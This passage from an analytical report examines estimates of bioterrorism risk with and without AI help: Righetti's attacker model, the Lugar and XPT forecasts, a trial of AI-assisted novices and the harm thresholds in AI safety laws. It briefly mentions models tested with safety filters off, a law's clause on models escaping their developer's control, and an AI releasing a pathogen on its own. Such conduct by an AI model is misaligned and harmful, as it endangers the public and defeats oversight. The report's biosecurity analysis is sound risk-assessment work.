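In the main text, Righetti relies mostly on the attempt rates from the weapons cases (0.01 per million) and the presidential plots (0.1 per million). If the higher rate applied to all 97,500 people who could succeed, there would be an epidemic about every 500 years; at the lower rate, about every 5,000 years. His own figure for science graduates, 0.03 per million, is halfway between the two rates on a logarithmic scale.

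But the higher rate seems to be a mistake. The United States had an average of about 175 million adults over the nearly 80 years since the war, or some 14 billion person-years. Thirty-two plots in that time is about one per 400 million person-years, the correct figure given in the appendix, or 0.0025 per million. The main text gives the rate as 32 per 400 million, probably because somebody put the number of plots next to a figure that already accounted for it. At the corrected rate, plots against presidents are four times rarer than the weapons cases, so they are no reason to raise the estimate above 0.01. The halfway point would be 0.005, a sixth of the rate Righetti used.

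His appendix concludes that about one person in a billion would make a serious attempt each year, or 0.001 per million, with an interval of 0.0002 to 0.02. The model's rate of 0.03 is above the top of that interval. He also expects such attempts to be more than ten times rarer than mass shootings or pilot suicides. In the model, however, graduates attempt to cause an epidemic at twice the rate of public mass shootings, and biologists do so at about the rate of pilot suicides.

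Part of this gap is defensible because the shootings are completed crimes, while an attempt in the model may be a month of failed work that nobody hears about. Righetti suspects the public record misses most plots. It contains about eight American cases involving the poison ricin this century, roughly 0.3 a year, but some experts told him that more than ten people a year intend to use it.

Multiplying the number of people by the attempt rate gives the model's prediction of about 2.6 serious attempts a year worldwide, or nearly 80 in 30 years at today's population. The Maryland database has 13 individuals who sought a biological agent other than a toxin between 1993 and 2024, and few of them can have been trying to start an epidemic. The model can be right only if the database misses at least five in six attempts. That is possible for failed attempts by people working alone, but it is a large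 assumption.

Changing the graduates' rate alone would have little effect on the headline figure, which depends mainly on the rate of 0.3 per million for biologists. Righetti gives biologists a higher rate because they know that such an attack is possible and have a better chance of success, and he points to Bruce Ivins, the suspected sender of the anthrax letters. These are good reasons for a higher rate, but nobody has data showing that it should be ten times higher. If all three rates were a sixth of what he assumed, an epidemic would occur about once in 4,000 years instead of once in 650.

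The class of groups that might have used a contagious disease also includes groups too large to count as lone attackers under Righetti's definition. Its only strong case, Aum Shinrikyo, is one of these, and its six weaker cases include al-Qaeda and Islamic State. Members of a group can encourage each other to do things that few would do alone, but they also have to agree on a plan, so it is hard to say whether the rate for groups should be higher or lower than the rate for lone attackers.

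### From a release to a death toll

Righetti estimated the chance that a release becomes an epidemic by multiplying a 40% chance that any known virus design could cause one, a 50% chance that the attacker would identify it, and an 80% chance that the outbreak would then take off. The product is 16%, which he rounded up to 20%. He relied partly on private conversations and withheld some details for safety. In the larger survey, answers about whether a suitable design exists fell into a low cluster and a high one, so few respondents would have accepted a figure in the middle.

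Righetti based the death toll on the severity of natural pandemics, mainly using the curve of Marani and colleagues. He simplified it to a range from 100,000 to 10 million deaths, with a mean of 2.5 million, which raises the bottom of the distribution and lowers the top. He raised the bottom because someone who intends harm is less likely to cause one of the mildest epidemics. On the original curve, about half of all detectable epidemics kill fewer than 115,000 people a year at today's population. Lowering the top is a large judgement about the tail. He found that leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people cuts the average on the historical curves by more than half, but such epidemics contribute only about 3% of his own average if his range describes a log-normal curve.

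### What AI would change

Righetti considers a future AI system that passes two tests before its developer adds any safeguards. In the first, a randomised trial, access to the system raises the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus in a laboratory within three months by 10 percentage points. In the second, graduates write attack plans with the system's help, and experts chosen by the US national security community rate the plans satisfactory, with an average score of 7 out of 9. Teams using only the internet scored 3.5 in an earlier study.

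He estimates that such a system would raise the number of people who could succeed from 89,000 to 981,000, and the chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.05% a year, with an interval of 0.15 to 12.75%. The number of capable people rises elevenfold but the risk only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people are less likely than biologists to try. GovAI's web summary of *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives a rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, which matches his reviewers' median estimate rather than his own in the full report.

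The trial would measure only part of this increase. The table adds his changes one at a time, using the central values. The total differs slightly from the 1.05% in his simulations.

| Change | Chance of an epidemic per year |
|---|---|
| No AI assistance | 0.15% |
| Science graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
| Others' laboratory success rises from 0.05% to 1% | 0.56% |
| Biologists' laboratory success doubles to 40% | 0.68% |
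| Attempt rates double for graduates and others | 1.13% |

A trial with the specified result would justify only the step to 0.47%, about three times the risk without AI. The rest of the sevenfold increase depends on assumptions about people outside the trial and about motives it did not measure. These assumptions are not unreasonable, since a system that helps graduates would probably help other people too.

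Nearly half of the increase comes from the assumption that AI would make people more willing to try. Righetti argues that someone who expects to need a year for a 1% chance of success is less likely to begin than someone who expects to need three months for a 20% chance. This is plausible, but the size of the effect is unknown. Terrorist methods and motives come in waves, and jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen in the 2010s. But COVID-19 does not seem to have made Islamic State or al-Qaeda more interested in biological weapons. If attempt rates among people other than the biologists rose tenfold instead of doubling, the same calculation would give 4.7% a year.

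Ability and motivation multiply each other's effects. In Righetti's simulations, raising only graduates' laboratory success rate to 10% results in fewer than 10,000 deaths a year. Raising only their attempt rate to one per million results in fewer than 33,000. Doing both results in more than 100,000. An AI company that tests only what its model can do will therefore miss much of the risk if the model also makes attacks more attractive.

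### Why 2,000 deaths and not 3,750

A 0.15% chance of 2.5 million deaths comes to 3,750 expected deaths a year, but Righetti reports 2,000, with an interval of 146 to 35,000. He ran 100,000 simulations, drawing a value for every factor from its range each time, and his charts show that 2,000 is the median result. He calls this figure "expected deaths", but an expected value is a mean, which can differ greatly from the median.

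Suppose a forecaster thinks the true figure is equally likely to be 200, 2,000 or 35,000 deaths a year. The median is 2,000, but the mean is 12,400, because the highest possibility raises the average far more than the lowest reduces it. Multiplying several uncertain factors produces a similarly lopsided distribution, since the product can be very large when most of the factors are high but can never fall below zero. In Righetti's calculation of how many Americans might act on extreme beliefs, the mean is also well above the median, at 0.46 attempts a year compared with 0.1.

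The 3,750 figure combines a probability close to the median with a mean death toll, so it is not the mean either. A log-normal curve with 90% of its values between 100,000 and 10 million has a median of only 1 million. Multiplying that by 0.15% gives 1,500, fairly close to the reported 2,000.

If the simulated results are roughly log-normal, their mean can be estimated from the interval:

σ = ln(35,000 ÷ 146) ÷ 3.29 ≈ 1.67

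mean ≈ 2,000 × e^(σ²/2) ≈ 8,000

Here σ is the standard deviation of the logarithms, and 3.29 is the width of a 90% interval in standard deviations. The table repeats the calculation for the AI scenarios. In the last scenario, AI also helps people find more dangerous viruses, and Righetti raises the central death toll to 10 million.

| Scenario | Chance of an epidemic per year | Reported deaths per year (90% interval) | Chance × central death toll | Approximate mean |
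|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI assistance | 0.15% | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 3,750 | 8,000 |
| AI passes both tests | 1.05% | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) | 26,000 | 58,000 |
| AI also finds new viruses | 1.3% | 52,000 (4,000–985,000) | 130,000 | 210,000 |

Righetti's ranges therefore imply about four times as many expected deaths as he reports. He values a life at $8.75 million and puts the cost of passing both tests at about $100 billion a year, based on 12,000 extra deaths. Using the means gives about 50,000 extra deaths and a cost of more than $400 billion. The mean is the right figure for comparing costs and benefits, because a policy that prevents these deaths also prevents them in the worst cases.

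The mean is also much more sensitive than the median to how uncertain the forecaster is. If Righetti had kept the median of 2,000 but widened the interval to 50 to 100,000, the mean would have been about 29,000. A less certain forecaster will therefore report more expected deaths, even without new evidence of danger, so it helps to see both figures and to know which one somebody is using.

### Correlated factors

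Several reviewers of an early draft warned that laboratory and operational success are probably correlated, which makes it wrong to multiply their average rates. Righetti therefore estimated operational success only among people who would already have succeeded in the laboratory. Those who got that far through skill rather than luck have a better than average chance at the operational stage. To keep the model simple, he adjusted the figure by judgement instead of adding a formal correlation. That may be why the report still contains three different values for graduates.

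AI could weaken this correlation. Without help, a graduate who succeeds in the laboratory is probably exceptional. If AI gets ordinary graduates through that stage, their success there no longer shows much about their ability to avoid mistakes elsewhere. Righetti assumes that this cancels out whatever AI adds through better planning, so passing the planning test does not raise the chance of operational success in the AI scenario. Uncertainty about that chance also matters more with AI, because biologists are no longer the main source of risk. Using 50% for graduates and others, instead of 26%, would raise the chance of an epidemic with AI from 1.1% to almost 2% a year.

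Errors in the estimates can be correlated too. Suppose two factors are each equally likely to be ten times too low or ten times too high. The corrected product is on average about 25 times the original if the errors are independent, and about 50 times if both factors are always wrong in the same direction. Someone who underestimates the motivation of graduates has probably underestimated that of biologists as well, since both estimates rely on the same sparse records. A simulation that draws the two factors independently will give an interval that is too narrow and a mean that is too low.

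The model also uses the same chance of an epidemic and the same death toll for all three groups, although a trained biologist could probably cause a worse epidemic than a novice. The experts and forecasters who reviewed the report thought the chance of an epidemic should differ between groups. If it did, and the overall average stayed the same, biologists would account for even more of the baseline risk. AI's help for novices would also matter less, since many of the people it made capable would cause small outbreaks or none.

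### Eleven reviewers

In March and April 2025, Righetti asked six experts and five superforecasters (people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments) to make their own estimates with the model. The experts included Rocco Casagrande of Gryphon Scientific, the consultancy that carried out the official assessment of laboratory risks, and Kathleen Vogel, who has written about whether fears of biological weapons are exaggerated. Righetti advised everyone to spend about five hours, and paid the experts $1,000 and the superforecasters $400. Participants could also depart from the model and give an overall judgement.

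| | Righetti | Median of reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an epidemic per year without AI | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 0.1% (0.01–1%) |
| Chance when AI passes both tests | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Deaths per year without AI | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 2,000 (100–68,000) |
| Deaths per year when AI passes both tests | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

The close agreement is weaker support than it looks. The reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's reasoning and estimates, which probably pulled their answers towards his. They then saw a summary of each other's answers and could revise their own. He acknowledges that informing people risks influencing them, and the larger survey avoided this by asking people who had not seen his figures.

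The reviewers also disagreed more than the medians suggest. On several factors, some reviewers' 90% intervals did not overlap, so at least one of them must have been badly overconfident or had a different question in mind. The high estimates were about ten times the low ones for the number of capable people, a hundred times for the chance of an epidemic and a thousand times for deaths.

The experts' median answers are also hard to reconcile. Their median estimate of the chance of an epidemic tripled with AI, from 0.2% to 0.6% a year, but their median estimate of deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000. This can happen without any expert being inconsistent, because the median for each question may come from a different person. The difference between two medians therefore can't be treated as the experts' estimate of what AI adds.

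### Attackers and weapons left out

Righetti chose lone attackers because they are among the least able to cause an epidemic today, which leaves AI the most room to make a difference. Several sources he cites suggest that small organisations with more money and staff could already cause one. The model excludes such organisations, as well as states, accidents, people who would use the threat of a disease to make demands, and weapons that do not spread from person to person. A 1993 US government study estimated that a large anthrax attack on Washington could kill between 130,000 and 3 million people, as many as a pandemic, but Righetti thinks only a better-resourced group could carry out such an attack.

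He therefore suggests treating the result as a lower bound on the total biological risk from an AI system at this level. The total must be higher than the risk from lone attackers, but his estimate of the lone-attacker risk could still be too high. If the true attempt rate is nearer to the one in a billion in his appendix, the chance that a lone attacker starts an epidemic would stay below 0.15% a year even if AI made ten times as many people capable of starting one.

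## Expert forecasts of human-caused epidemics

Righetti asked experts to estimate the separate steps towards an epidemic. Other researchers have asked experts directly how likely an epidemic or an attack is, hoping that informed judgement can make up for the missing reference class. A few of these forecasts are now old enough to compare with what happened.

### The Lugar survey

In late 2004 and early 2005, Richard Lugar, chairman of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, sent a questionnaire to 132 experts on national security and weapons of mass destruction, and 85 replied. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) gives their estimates for four kinds of attack. The biological question concerned a major terrorist attack with "numerous fatalities" but did not define "numerous".

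| Kind of attack | Median, within 5 years | Median, within 10 years | Average, within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 10% | 20% | 29.2% |
| Biological | 10% | 20% | 32.6% |
| Chemical | 15% | 15% | 30.5% |
| Radiological ("dirty bomb") | 25% | 40% | 39.8% |

Lugar thought the answers implied a chance of up to 50% that at least one of these attacks would happen within five years, and up to 70% within ten.

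Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, report that none of the attacks had happened in the nearly two decades since, and judge the experts' predictions to be poor. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2009) had already remarked that 2010 would have to be a terrible year for the five-year estimates to prove right. Both are too harsh on the typical respondent, since someone who gives a biological attack a 20% chance thinks it is 80% likely not to happen. Booker and colleagues calculate that the average five-year forecasts imply a roughly 50% chance of three five-year periods in a row without an attack, and compare this to flipping a coin. But 50% may have been the correct probability, even though no attack happened.

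The four kinds of attack together provide a better test. Lugar's combined figure of 70% implies a 30% chance of ten years without an attack, and about a 10% chance of nineteen such years if the same risk had continued. The lack of attacks is therefore modest evidence that the group's estimates were too high, and stronger evidence against the estimates of the most worried respondents. Of the 79 people who answered the ten-year biological question, 32 gave a probability of at least 40%, and four gave 97% or more.

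The answers also show that the experts had little evidence to rely on. Booker and colleagues estimate that the kind of weapon and the length of the period explain only 8% of the variation between answers. Most of the rest presumably came from differences between the experts. The bracket from 50 to 59% received about three times as many answers as the brackets on either side, probably because people say "fifty-fifty" to mean that they don't know.

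Lugar warned that his survey was not a scientific poll. He chose experts whose opinions he valued, and he was campaigning for more spending to stop the spread of such weapons. None of the 84 who answered a question about spending thought their own country spent too much. Booker and colleagues found that most documents that later cited the survey left out his warning.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much more careful exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), from June to October 2022. In it, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, including 14 specialists in biological risk, made forecasts, explained them and tried to change each other's minds. The organisers feared that open discussion of the worst biological outcomes could produce dangerous ideas, so they asked about those outcomes only in private surveys before and after the tournament. Williams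 gives the medians from the later survey in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* Here, a catastrophe means that at least 10% of humanity dies within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people are left alive.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from a natural pathogen | 1% | 0.85% |
| Catastrophe from an engineered pathogen | 0.8% | 3% |
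| Extinction from a natural pathogen | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Extinction from an engineered pathogen | 0.01% | 1% |

These rows do not separate deliberate misuse from accidents, because "engineered" describes the pathogen and not anyone's intent. An engineered pathogen could escape by accident, and an attacker could use a natural one.

The experts' median probability is about four times the superforecasters' for an engineered catastrophe and a hundred times theirs for extinction. Most of the gap on extinction therefore comes from what the groups expect to happen once a catastrophe is under way. Dividing each group's median for extinction by its median for catastrophe implies that about 1 in 80 engineered catastrophes would end in extinction according to the superforecasters, and 1 in 3 according to the experts. These fractions are rough, but they suggest that the groups disagree mainly about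 epidemics larger than any on record, where the curves fitted to natural epidemics also diverge.

The gap widened as the tournament's participants debated. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction from engineered pathogens fell about tenfold, while the experts' rose slightly. Only seven of the fourteen biorisk experts completed the later survey, but Williams notes the same changes among the people who answered both times.

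The participants still used reference classes. For a natural pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity within five years, most teams started from a base rate of 0.3 to 0.35% a year, which gives 20 to 24% by 2100. They then lowered that estimate, mainly because of modern medicine, though no record shows how large the reduction should be. The final medians were 3.6% for superforecasters, about a sixth of the starting estimate, and 8.1% for biorisk experts, about a third.

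For biological weapons, the teams disagreed about whether to count attempts and suspected attacks or only confirmed, successful ones. Most counted only events that met the question's death threshold, which usually gave a base rate of zero, and then forecast a rate well above that. The median superforecaster expected one attack by terrorists or other non-state attackers that killed at least 1,000 people by 2050, and the median biorisk expert expected two. For comparison, the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people.

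The order reversed for attacks that kill at least 100,000 people by 2050. The experts' median forecast was zero attacks by states and zero by non-state attackers, while the superforecasters expected 0.15 and 0.038, respectively. Some of the reversal may come from the earlier deadline and from the use of medians, which can obscure a minority's higher estimates. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have based their overall estimates on particular ways an epidemic could start. Or the experts may have had other routes in mind, such as an AI system that releases a pathogen on its own.

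The biorisk experts are also an unusual sample. The institute recruited some of them through organisations and websites concerned with human extinction. Williams said in reply to a reader that they were probably more worried than people at an ordinary health security conference.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, so past accuracy does not settle which group to believe. Both groups underestimated progress in AI. On three tests, AI systems achieved scores that experts had given a 21 to 44% chance and superforecasters a 7 to 20% chance, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

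*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) nevertheless treats the tournament as its "gold standard" for the risk of biological catastrophe, on the grounds that better estimates probably don't exist. That may well be true, but an analyst who uses the tournament's estimates still has to choose which group of forecasters to rely on, and that choice changes the estimated risk of extinction a hundredfold.

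### The 2025 study

In the institute's next study, Williams and colleagues surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then asked how that chance would change in thirteen scenarios in which AI systems reached certain capabilities by early 2026.

| What the experts assumed | Median chance in 2028 |
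|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI and on DNA orders | 0.4% |

The superforecasters' answers followed a similar pattern. The last row covers a combination of safeguards in which AI companies keep their most capable models off the open internet and make them resist attempts to get round their restrictions, and the law requires companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. Based on the experts' median forecasts, these safeguards together would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk.

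If half of all non-experts could make influenza virus, that should be much more alarming than a high score on a written test, but the table shows a slightly lower median estimate for it. The difference may be noise, since a median from 46 people is imprecise. Respondents may also have recognised a worrying scenario and raised their estimates a few-fold without weighing how worrying it was.

The 0.3% covers accidental releases as well as attacks, because the institute counts both as human-caused. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, explains this definition for a later survey. The reference class for accidents may include the 1977 influenza. If it killed about 5 people in 100,000 worldwide, it caused some 200,000 deaths, and most of the proposed explanations for it involve a laboratory or a vaccine trial. One such epidemic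 in about 50 years would be a rate of 2% a year, nearly seven times the experts' median. A single disputed event is poor evidence for a rate, though, and the origin of COVID-19 is disputed as well. The organisers of the 2022 tournament counted outbreaks of disputed origin as fractions of an event, so an outbreak with a 30% chance of having come from a laboratory would count as 0.3.

Respondents can also disagree widely around a median of 0.3%. In the later survey, Parry and colleagues asked 77 people nearly the same question, and the median was again 0.3%. A quarter of them answered 0.005% or less and a quarter answered 1% or more, so the middle half of the answers spanned a 200-fold range.

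### A threshold that AI had already passed

Most participants in the 2025 study thought AI would not match the top virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030. The institute then tested this with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched them by April 2025, within months of the survey.

The experts might not put the risk at 1.5% today. They gave that figure on the assumption that AI would pass the test, and people may think differently once an event they imagined has happened. An expert who expected AI to pass the test in 2032 would have pictured very capable AI. On learning that a 2025 model could pass, the same expert might decide that AI was more dangerous than they had thought, or that the test was a worse measure of danger.

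The later survey suggests that the second reaction was common, or that the news had little effect. Parry and colleagues ran it after o3 had passed the threshold, and the median was still 0.3%. The participants were different, more of them were superforecasters, and some may not have heard about o3. Even so, when a model passes a test, policymakers can't simply take the forecast that assumed that capability as the current risk.

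### A trial with 153 novices

A test score matters to this risk mainly if it shows that AI can help people do things they otherwise could not. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested for such help in a laboratory. They had 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, work alone for eight weeks on tasks that together stand in for making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some of the models' safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet.

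Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance. A rough 95% interval, calculated from these counts, runs from 10 percentage points worse with AI to 7 points better. The 10-point improvement in Righetti's scenario therefore looks unlikely for these models and tasks, though he was considering a different task and a longer period.

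The trial could easily have missed a smaller effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

They therefore ran an analysis they had not planned, which combined the results of all the tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval ranges from a moderate hindrance to a large benefit, although the analysis gives an 86% chance that AI helped at least a little. The 1.42 figure is for one task, so multiplying it by itself for each task in a sequence would be a mistake. The same analysis gives 1.32 for the whole core sequence.

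Other results also point to a modest benefit. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without it. On the task where AI seemed to help most, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it. Yet people in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the weeks, those with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

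Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, and the tasks did not have to fit together into one project, so the trial leaves out several obstacles a real attacker would face. The models date from mid-2025, and AI companies have since released much more capable ones. The researchers warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate.

### How well forecasters predicted the trial

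Before the results came out, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them.

| | Completed the core tasks without AI | Completed the core tasks with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The typical forecaster overestimated the success rate with AI about fivefold. Superforecasters were the most accurate and virologists the least, perhaps because people who have done this work for years forget how hard it is for a beginner. This ranking is tentative because the groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant. It also changes when the measure is how much AI improves the chance of success. The virologists' medians imply that AI would make success 1.3 times as likely, very close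 to the combined analysis's estimate of 1.32, while the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. Virologists may have understood AI's contribution better than the other groups did, but novices' abilities less well.

Parry and colleagues picked out the 15 people who had best predicted what novices would do in the laboratory trial. Their median for the risk of an epidemic in 2028 was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for everyone, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.01% to 0.725%. They disagreed about epidemics almost as much as everyone else, so their estimate lacks the extra weight that agreement would have given it. Much of the risk depends on things the trial did not involve, such as how many people would want to start an epidemic.

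Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again after seeing the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the epidemic risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 most accurate forecasters, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. The estimates also moved closer together, but this may not mean they became more accurate, because the forecasters had also seen each other's answers.

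The institute also asked forecasters how the results of a repeat trial with newer models would change their estimates. If 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median estimate of the epidemic risk would rise to 0.7%. If half succeeded with AI, it would rise to 1.3%. Most forecasters predicted much lower success rates with AI, 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. These predictions may prove too low, since forecasters had already underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests.

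Forecasters have therefore underestimated how quickly AI's scores on biology tests would rise and overestimated how much AI would help novices in the laboratory. The first error makes estimates of the risk too low and the second makes them too high. The errors may partly cancel, but nobody can tell by how much.

### Whether such numbers should guide policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore probabilities of this kind. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* is about human extinction caused by AI, but much of their reasoning applies more widely. They see only three ways to justify a probability to someone who doubts it. A forecaster can count similar past events, as car insurers do. A forecaster can calculate it from a reliable theory, which works fairly well for asteroid impacts. A forecaster can also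 offer a personal judgement and point to a good record. They argue that extinction by AI has no similar past events and no adequate theory, so only judgement remains, and that a good record on elections is no evidence of skill at predicting something so different.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that a habit of overestimating rare events would not show up in a forecaster's record. Suppose two forecasters both know the true probability of every event, but the second never gives a figure below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster had the better Brier score, which is the average squared difference between each forecast and what happened.

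That number is so large mainly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck in which questions each one gets affects their scores much more than the difference in skill does. If both answered the same questions, about 80,000 forecasts would be enough, of which about 800 would concern events with a true probability below 1%. That is still far out of reach for catastrophes, because nobody has a record of 800 resolved forecasts about rare disasters.

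The objection is only partly right for human-caused epidemics, since accidents and natural epidemics are usable reference classes for how an infection spreads. It applies almost entirely to the number of serious attempts and their chance of success. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that expert panels estimating these have no equivalent of the incident records on cyber attacks. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) considered replacing scarce and expensive experts with AI systems, as SaferAI did for most of its cyber models. They found it promising that the simulated answers correlate with human ones, but they also regarded the accuracy of the human answers as an unsolved problem, so the correlation is weak evidence that the simulated answers are accurate.

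The usual reply is that governments can't avoid probabilities, because every decision about a defence implies one. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (2024) quotes a 2005 paper that calls it "a meaningless exercise" to weigh the costs and benefits of a defence without some estimate of how likely the attack is. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, similarly thinks it is important to record what people believe, even though "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" (80,000 Hours, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*).

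The implied probability is easy to calculate. Suppose that a human-caused epidemic would kill a million people on average, that a life is worth $1.3 million, as Glennerster and colleagues assume, and that a measure costing $100 million a year would halve the chance of such an epidemic. The measure is worth its cost if the yearly chance is above:

$100 million ÷ (0.5 × $1.3 trillion) ≈ 0.015%

A government that rejects the measure because of its cost is acting as if the chance were lower than that, whether or not anyone has estimated it.

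This does not show that an expert median is the right number to use. The 2005 paper wrongly cites Lugar's 29.2% as the chance of a nuclear attack on the United States, when the question was about an attack anywhere in the world. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that people can give a figure more authority than its origins justify.

How much the unreliability matters depends on the price of the measure. At $10 million a year, the same measure would be worth buying at any chance above 0.0015%. That is lower than the 0.005% at the bottom quarter of the institute's forecasters, so a government could buy it without deciding which of them to believe. At $1 billion a year, the chance would have to exceed 0.15%. After the trial, the median forecast was 0.2% among all the forecasters, which would justify the measure, but 0.10% among the 15 most accurate, which is too low. Narayanan and Kapoor's demand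 for a justification that the public can examine is hardest to meet for measures this expensive, and for rules, such as a ban on freely downloadable AI models, that burden people who may reasonably doubt the forecast.

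## Pandemic-sized harm as a threshold in AI safety policies and laws

AI companies and legislators have mostly written rules that don't depend on estimating how likely a catastrophe is. Some rules specify an amount of harm, and others require precautions once an AI model has a specified capability. When these rules refer to past disasters, they do so to describe the size of a harm, which requires less evidence than any other use of a pandemic comparison.

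### How the policies and laws define catastrophe

OpenAI's main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, is built around "severe harm". A footnote in the April 2025 version defines this as "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" or "hundreds of billions of ...". OpenAI says it set the bar high so that the worst risks would get enough attention. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the company still used the framework's levels in November to rate a new hacking model "Critical".

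Anthropic's equivalent, its Responsible Scaling Policy, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. Neither specifies a number of deaths or a dollar amount of damage. According to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the policy, CB-1 covers models that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain known chemical or biological weapons and use them, if the weapons have "serious potential for catastrophic damages".

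Anthropic's CB-2 threshold covers novel weapons and uses COVID-19 as a point of comparison. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, describes harms "far beyond those of past catastrophes in this category such as COVID-19". At that time, the threshold concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert members. Anthropic (2026) revised it in May, and according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a model must now be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon.

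The laws specify the size of the harm more exactly than the policies do. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines "catastrophic risk" as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's most advanced models will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The final version of New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses essentially the same definition. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 had set the threshold at 100 people.

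OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with such laws, refers to "greater than 50 fatalities" and leaves out serious injuries. An attack that badly injured 60 people and killed nobody would meet California's definition but not OpenAI's example. The difference may not matter in practice, because OpenAI offers the figure as one case of severe harm, not a complete definition.

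### From fifty casualties to a pandemic

The table compares these thresholds with three events. The casualty figure for the 2001 attacks covers all the sites, so it is higher than the 2,749 deaths in New York alone.

| Rule or event | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the final RAISE Act | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage |
| OpenAI's "severe harm" | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
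| Anthropic's CB-1 | No number | No number |
| Anthropic's CB-2 | No number, but far worse than COVID-19 | No number |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | 5 killed, 17 others ill | Over $1 billion, by an FBI estimate |
| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | 2,977 killed, thousands injured | $33 to 36 billion in New York, by a Federal Reserve estimate |
| COVID-19 | About 7 million reported deaths, and probably over 15 million in all | About $14 trillion in lost output, by an IMF estimate |

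The reported deaths from COVID-19 are about 140,000 times the casualty threshold in the two laws. A company could therefore comply with SB 53, OpenAI's framework and Anthropic's policy while using "catastrophic" for events that differ in size by a factor of 100,000 or more. Anthropic avoids confusion by stating that it uses the word in its plain meaning, for outcomes such as existential threats, and that it covers the legal definitions in separate documents.

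The anthrax letters fall far below the laws' casualty threshold, but might meet the $1 billion threshold if the cost of decontaminating buildings counts as property damage. The attacks of 11 September meet both legal thresholds and OpenAI's threshold for casualties, but by the estimate above, their cost was well below its economic threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars. The Oregon restaurant poisonings, the largest known biological attack by terrorists in the twentieth century, put some 45 people in hospital and so might have fallen just short of the Californian definition.

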